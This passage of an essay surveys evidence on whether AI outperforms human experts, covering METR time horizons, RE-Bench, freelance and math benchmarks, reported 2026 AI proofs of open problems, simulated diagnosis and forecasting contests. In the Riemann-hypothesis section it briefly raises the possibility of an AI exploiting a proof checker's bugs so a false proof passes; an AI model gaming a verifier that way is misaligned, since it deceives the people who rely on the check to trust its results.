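| Research gets harder | Yes for the thinking, less for the experiments |
| AI can't form new concepts of its own | Unclear; it may take a new way of training |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work | Partly, by helping people to create and run tests |
| People deliberately slow AI down | No, though competition might weaken their resolve |

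A shortage of human-written training data need not stop models from improving. Researchers expect high-quality human writing to run out later this decade, and models that train carelessly on their own output stop improving or get worse. But AlphaZero improved by learning from its own games, and language models can do something similar by using extra computation to improve an answer and then training on the result.

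This kind of self-improvement works only if there is a way to tell whether the new answer is better. In Go, the rules determine who won, but nobody yet has a broad, fast and reliable enough test for general intelligence above the human level. Genewein and colleagues warn that without one, self-improvement could stall or even make the system worse. More computing power would then produce more answers without showing which of them to learn from.

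## Timed contests between AI and experts in research and paid work

The most direct way to measure an AI's lead in research is to give the AI and a group of experts the same problem and the same total working time. The result can depend heavily on how much time they get. In 2024, the best AI agents (language models that can write and run code on their own) were far ahead of experts when both had two hours, but far behind when both had 32.

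### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

Those results come from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks that Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024. One task is to make a program for graphics chips run as fast as possible. Another is to work out from small experiments which settings would suit a much larger training run. A computer scores each result, giving 0 for the solution everyone starts with and 1 for a strong solution the researchers had prepared. Results better than the researchers' solution can score above 1.

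Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About a quarter of those attempts matched or beat the prepared solution.

| Total time for each side | Best AI agents' score |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Four times the experts' |
| 8 hours | Slightly below the experts' |
| 32 hours | Half the experts' |

Experts have to read the code and choose an approach before making any progress, so their scores were probably still low at two hours, when the agents scored four times as high. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained much less from extra time than the experts did.

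Part of the reason is how they spent it. An agent didn't work for 32 hours without a break. METR divided the time budget into many short attempts and counted only the best one, a method called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. If a single attempt has a chance p of reaching a certain score, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an AI makes repeated half-hour attempts at a task, each with a 5% chance of success. Two hours allow four attempts and a 19% chance that at least one succeeds, eight hours allow 16 attempts and a 56% chance, and 32 hours allow 64 attempts and a 96% chance. But if the solution takes more than half an hour to build, the chance is zero however many attempts the AI makes. Each attempt also starts from scratch, while a person can build on their earlier work.

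The experts' 32-hour result also combined separate eight-hour attempts, so it may understate what one expert could do with 32 hours on the same task.

### Why performance curves cross

People could still beat chess programs in slow games after they had begun losing fast ones. In 1994 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost blitz and rapid games to programs running on desktop computers. He didn't lose a match of slow games until Deep Blue beat him in 1997. As in handicap chess, people made far fewer mistakes when they had more time to think.

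The same pattern appears whenever one side starts higher and the other gains more from extra time. Suppose an AI leads an expert by 0.3 points at two hours, and each doubling of the time gives the expert 0.15 points more than it gives the AI. The expert catches up after two doublings, at eight hours. In general, if the AI leads by L at time t₀ and the expert gains g more per doubling, the curves cross at

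t = t₀ × 2^(L/g)

If a new AI scores 0.15 points more at every contest length, experts overtake it at 16 hours instead of eight. Another 0.15 points moves that to 32 hours. So if the AI's score rises steadily, the length of contest it can win grows exponentially.

A new AI may also make better use of time. If it gains as much from each doubling of time as the expert does, g is zero and the AI stays ahead however long the contest lasts. Chess programs are now roughly in this position, since they beat champions at every time limit used in tournaments. For long research projects, gaining more from each doubling could matter more than a better start.

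### How METR estimates a time horizon

Since 2025 METR has mainly tracked progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the estimate works. METR first pays professionals to do each task and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

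odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is four hours and b is 1, it has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour one. This is the Elo formula with the task as the opponent and a task rating that rises with the logarithm of the task's length.

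A four-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR wants long tasks that nobody could easily split up, such as repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks.

The people METR hires are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they don't know the project when they start a task. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a capable newcomer a day.

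GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half of the time on tasks that took people that long. Its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

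### Twenty-seven hours

METR's latest results suggest that people have lost much of the advantage they had on RE-Bench. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that publicly available models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models' time horizons were up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

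Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. From 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. If b in the formula above is about 1, tenfold growth multiplies the odds of success on a fixed task by ten, a gain of 400 Elo points a year. Chess programs gained about 38 a year on average. This comparison is only a loose guide to the pace, because the tasks, unlike chess opponents, don't improve or respond to what the AI does.

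If the trend continued for another year, the time horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. In January, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure is only slightly above 24 hours, though METR measured it on different tasks.

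### The difficulty of measuring long tasks

The 27-hour figure is less certain than the doubling time. To measure a 40-hour task properly, METR has to pay several professionals for a week each, and some of them will fail the task. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

A second problem is that when models succeed at nearly every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which success would fall to 50%, because that length may be longer than any task in the test. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, for which Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then used. The November update added much longer tasks.

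In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

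The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice what it should be, every time horizon would double too, and the growth rate would stay the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which outsiders can't test. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

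### Tasks that need judgement

The main doubt about the trend is whether it applies to work that a computer can't score. METR's tasks are clear and self-contained, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when people assessed the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

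The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

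But the designs are getting better. A year ago, METR rated models' work on this task "clearly below the bar". It now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings don't show how fast the gap is closing, because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

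### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines real work that the company's researchers handed to its agents. It estimates that on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. The odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months. The true improvement may be larger or smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may become more ambitious as the agents improve.

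Success rates vary widely around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Although both are technical work in the same company, the odds of success were about 11 times higher for the checks.

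An agent that matches a person's work in the same amount of time could still cost more than the person. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used about $23,000.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's tasks. Naam used the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models of early September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. By the same calculation, Google's was about nine minutes. When Naam compared each company's figure with the extrapolation for the same model, the ratios were smaller, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

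Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, whose progress METR had just assessed, because Anthropic has published less detailed data.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over can't be done as described, nobody could succeed at 80% of them, however short they were. The 80% time horizon would then reflect the quality of the instructions more than the ability of the agents. OpenAI's figures give this some support. Agents reach 80% only on 12-minute tasks but still succeed at 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their failure rate depends surprisingly little on length. Missing context, vague requests or a few weak skills could each produce that result.

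These data therefore count strongly against using METR's time horizons to predict what an agent can do in a particular job. They are weaker evidence about AI's lead over people, because researchers also fail at some of what they try. To measure that lead, OpenAI would have to give people the same tasks and instructions.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with professionals on paid freelance work. They collected projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, and gave the agents the same instructions and files. Reviewers judged whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than about 11 hours.

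The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3%. The odds of success rose about 27-fold. About half of the rise in percentage points came with this one model, because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

AI would equal people at a score of about 50%, or higher if reviewers allowed ties, because two equally good freelancers doing the same project would each do at least as well as the other about that often. By that standard, 41.3% is not far below parity. But clients also care how bad the failures are. A freelancer who narrowly loses a comparison still delivers something usable, while an agent may deliver a file that doesn't open, and both count equally as failures in the score.

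### Easy questions and consistent answers

Models that finish long projects still make mistakes on questions most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. For one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

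The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could test consistency. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be consistent than when one success in four tries was enough.

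Compounding errors explain much of the fall among the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but 50 in a row only 22% of the time. Long tasks contain many more than 50 steps, so agents that complete them must be catching and correcting many of their own errors. Extra reasoning helped Kelly and colleagues' models much less with pictures than with text, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

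The exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. People make mistakes too, so the 86% doesn't measure how far AI is behind them. It does show that a model's best performance is a poor predictor of its worst.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the work. Suppose an agent, like GPT-5, always succeeds at a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always fails at a third, and has an even chance at the rest. With four attempts at each task, it succeeds at least once on 65% of them but every time on only 35%. A laboratory with a reliable automatic test can discard the failed attempts and complete 65% of the tasks.

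## The record in mathematics, science and medicine

Outside games, AI has surpassed people by the widest margin in mathematics. Mathematics also has the most reliable automatic test of any science, because a computer can check a proof step by step.

### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the FrontierMath benchmark. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

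Part of the last jump may have come from fixing or removing faulty problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 of the 48 problems and removed another seven. That left 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 were solved. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong answers in the key, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 60% on the original version. The earlier models were therefore probably better than their scores suggest.

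OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that this access gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

### Problems that people had not solved

A benchmark needs someone who already knows the answers, so it can't show how far AI has gone beyond everyone. Open problems can. AI settled several famous ones in 2026:

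| Problem | Open since | Settled | Answer | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | False | Outside mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | False in three or more dimensions | A short calculation |
| Navier–Stokes problem | A prize problem since 2000 | September | The equations for fluids can break down | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | True | Lean |
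| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | November | True | Lean |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 20th century | December | False | Lean (main result) |

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. VP ≠ VNP means that one of two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers is far harder to compute than the other. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers the last result in the table, in which an OpenAI model constructed four-dimensional spaces that match an ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly.

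The unit distance problem is the easiest to explain. It is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly distance 1 apart when n points are placed on a flat surface (OpenAI, 2026). Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond until its short diagonal is also 1 gives five. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem, thought that for large n the number of pairs could be only slightly higher than n, specifically n^(1+e), with e shrinking towards zero as n grew.

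An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which e never falls below a fixed positive amount. According to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that e can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of points has to grow by a factor of 10⁵⁰ before each point has five times as many partners.

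The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map can be reversed near every point, a single map of the same kind can reverse it everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample in July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with another proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited a colleague with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The counterexample is so short that *Jacobian conjecture solution* tests it with a few lines of code.

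### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never gets much larger than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on the related problem of proving it for a share of the zeros. Mathematicians had proved it for 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t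 just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof.

In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows larger errors. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

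Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Volunteers checked it in only a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Lean's shared library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

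A proof checker can have bugs, and an AI system might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though he had not seen a model try to exploit one unless asked to. One of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof was Breitner's own, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

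### Correct but hard to understand

Nobody has read the whole of the AI's Riemann proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so this one hardly counts as one.

Their objection is a good reason not to equate settling questions with mathematical progress, because mathematicians often value a proof mainly for methods they can use elsewhere. But the objection doesn't show that AI is behind people at settling questions, and the lack of an explanation may be temporary. Human experts have already explained the October result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

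Much of the length was also unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had made the proof long partly as a joke. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A readable account is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on 13 assumptions it doesn't prove.

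### How much of the work was the AI's?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. Alpöge's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a more even division of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, for a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested repeating one operation √X times, or a million times for numbers up to a trillion.

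Nobody knows whether the mathematician or Claude could have succeeded alone. Claude had failed in August, but both the model and the human guidance may have changed by November. The result shows that a mathematician with AI can outperform mathematicians without it, as amateurs with computers once outperformed grandmasters at chess. In chess, the human partner's contribution later shrank to almost nothing.

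The unit distance result is better evidence of what AI can do on its own. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who in May called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. The Navier–Stokes result is harder to attribute to AI alone. It set off a dispute over how much OpenAI's model relied on human mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

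### Measuring a lead without a human score

No person has a score on the Riemann hypothesis to compare with Claude's, so one substitute is how long the problem stood open. People worked on it for 167 years, while Alpöge's timeline of the proof covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November. The ratio is about 1,500, but it means very little because few people worked on the problem full time and the AI had access to everything they had learned. A long wait does at least show that a problem was hard for people, if many of them tried to solve it.

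Another measure is how quickly AI solves problems. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many of them with Lean proofs. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were consistent, without understanding any of them. Counting results shows how fast AI can work, but a minor result counts as much as a great one.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean, or about 66 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI did it with AI in 17 hours. The estimate is based on 800 hours a page, which assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The comparison is also between human working hours and elapsed time, during which many copies of an AI may have been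 running. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the translation would have taken one person more than six years.

Software gives a similar comparison. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, works correctly. Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. These proofs can't each be counted as 20 person-years of work, because many may cover much less than the seL4 proof. One shows only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

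Cost is the most important measure for anyone paying for research, but companies seldom publish it. The largest results can be expensive. Williams's newsletter reported that OpenAI had spent millions on Navier–Stokes. Such results should become much cheaper if the cost of a fixed piece of AI work keeps falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

### The attempts that failed

Companies announce their successes and often say nothing about their failures, so a list of solved problems can make AI look more reliable than it is. A study of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, however, gives a full count. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the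 researchers thought an expert might have found any one of the results in a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken one expert nearly six years, so AlphaEvolve's advantage was covering many areas at once.

AI also often fails on the most famous problems. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes a private project in which an AI agent worked on the hypothesis for six months, up to May, without making progress towards a proof.

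If AI solves only the mathematics problems that happen to suit it, its successes are weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises a paper on an AI agent that solved nine of the thousands of questions Erdős posed, with Lean checking each step. Some of his questions may have stayed open because few people had tried them.

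In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis largely answers this objection. For decades, people had named it as the problem whose solution would signal dangerously capable AI, so it could not have been picked afterwards for being easy for machines. This is a strong reply to the charge of choosing easy problems, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed. Hidden failures make it hard to estimate how often AI succeeds or what a success costs, though a correct proof settles the question however many failures came before it.

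### Why checkable subjects moved first

As in self-play, an automatic check can reward correct answers during training, and it lets people discard failed attempts afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures of progress. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four had accelerated: a general index of ability, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines fitted best across all three, with a jump between them when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. After the jump, progress was two to three times as fast.

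All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch suggests that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. But the study didn't include a subject where answers are hard to check, so it couldn't test this directly.

WeirdML is the measure that didn't accelerate, even though a computer scores its results. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch thinks companies had not trained models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If Epoch's explanation is right, automatic checking makes fast progress possible, but companies still have to train models for the task.

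### Diagnosis in simulated cases

A doctor's diagnosis usually takes longer to confirm than a proof, and sometimes nobody ever confirms it. Researchers can get around this by using old cases in which the answer is known. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses:

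| Type of case | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap | AI's odds of being right, divided by the physicians' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 8.7 |
| More typical emergencies | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 4.5 |

The gap was larger on the hard cases almost entirely because the physicians did worse on them. The AI did about equally well on the hard and the easier cases. One likely reason is that a case can be hard for a generalist because the disease is rare, so a physician may never have seen it, but a language model may have read about it many times. An emergency may instead be hard because several common illnesses fit the same symptoms. More knowledge helps less there because the information about the patient may not be enough to tell the illnesses apart.

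The hard cases may also favour the AI for reasons other than skill. Medical journals tend to choose cases with a clear and instructive answer, and some of these may have been in a model's training data. The 47-point gap is also a lead over generalists working alone, who in a hospital could refer a patient with a rare disease to a specialist. The best specialists might have done much better.

A simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or get worse while waiting for a test. The doctor has to examine the patient, decide how urgent the problem is and choose a treatment, often while looking after other patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better care. To test whether the AI improves care, researchers would have to randomly assign real patients to care with or without it and compare their outcomes.

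### Ideas and experiments in the laboratory

In laboratory science, AI's lead is easiest to see in the ideas it produces. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues describe algorithms that designed experiments in quantum optics, the study of how individual particles of light behave. Researchers first dismissed some of the designs as impossible, but later work showed that those designs were right. The theory of such experiments is exact enough for a computer to predict what a design will do before anyone builds it, so this part of physics is unusually close to mathematics.

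AI has also done well at controlling equipment that gives fast feedback. Dharna and colleagues mention programs that controlled the superheated gas in a fusion reactor. Such a program can react faster than a person and gets a measurement after every action. This speed helps it control an experiment, which is only part of making a discovery.

Drug research lacks such quick feedback. Genewein and colleagues cite a system in which several AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and hold a tournament to choose the best hypotheses. The agents can produce and rank ideas very quickly, but only laboratory tests and then trials in patients can show that a drug works.

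Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and one in ten of its scientists' ideas turns out to be right. An AI system that supplies a thousand ideas of the same quality adds nothing, because the laboratory still confirms one a year. If the AI's best ten ideas include three that are right, the laboratory confirms three, so an AI that has ideas a hundred times as fast may still only triple the number of discoveries. The laboratory could make at most ten discoveries a year with the same ten tests, unless the AI also found a way to test faster or to learn more from each experiment.

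These examples don't compare AI with scientists who had the same equipment and number of experiments, so they can't show how large AI's lead in the laboratory is. They are good evidence that AI can quickly come up with ideas that experts miss. The evidence that it leads in confirmed findings is much weaker. A fair test would give AI systems and scientists the same number of experiments on the same question, then have an independent laboratory try to reproduce each side's claimed findings.

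## Forecasting, persuasion and conflict

Strategy depends largely on judging what will happen and influencing what other people do. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people's main weakness compared with machines is speed. Speed matters so much in chess that a human partner can hardly do better than play the program's moves, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. In forecasting and persuasion, they think people are already close to the limit set by chance. They are most confident about teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They admit their predictions are slightly vague, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such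 as impatience.

They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI rather than with unaided people, because people owe their power to their tools. But someone with an AI can always match it by copying its answers. By that standard, AI could never be far ahead of people, even if its human partners contributed nothing, as eventually happened in chess.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the evidence had already falsified the two predictions or soon would. So far, the forecasting prediction has held up better than the paper claimed.

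### Professional forecasters against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct test. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 96 of them. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed, and 99 questions went to both bots and professionals. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, and combined each side's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

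On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% will beat one who says 50% by an average of about 19 points.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season with a professional team:

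| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead almost disappeared in a year. The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), which implies that the true difference could easily be six points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

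AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 37th in summer 2025 and another came 33rd in spring 2026. Companies have since built much better specialised systems. One from Preseen came third that spring, and AI systems took the first two places in the summer Cup, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

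de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind. In 2025 he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, though he also works with Preseen.

The Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than the team comparison. Winning it means outscoring individuals, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. Forecasters can also collect more points by answering more questions, which favors programs because they don't tire. With more than a thousand entrants, as in spring, luck also has a lot to do with who comes first.

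In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on this separate test, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the superforecasters had last taken the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round with them for the autumn.

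### Has forecasting reached a ceiling?

The Economist wrote in September that the key question is whether there is a limit to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. The article appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026).

The bots gained about 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, but only one more by the summer, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This is roughly what would happen if people were already near the best achievable score and AI had just caught up with them.

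However, scores would level off in this way even if the bots kept improving steadily. Suppose a bot says 50% when the true chance is 80%, then halves its error twice:

| Bot's forecast | Error | Expected points behind a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | 19 |
| 65% | 15 points | 5.4 |
| 72.5% | 7.5 points | 1.5 |

The first halving gains almost 14 points and the second only four, so a slowdown in the score is weak evidence that skill is improving more slowly.

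Forecasting skill also has no absolute scale. As Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy, so forecasters can only be judged against one another. A tie between two teams therefore doesn't show whether they are at the best possible accuracy or far below it.

Two perfect forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability, so the teams' disagreements mean that at least one team was still making mistakes. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The spread of the scores implies that the teams typically disagreed by about as much as forecasts of 50% and 60% do. Correcting the mistakes might not gain much, because if 60% is right, it beats 50% by an average of only two points. There could be more room for improvement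 if both teams were missing the same clues.

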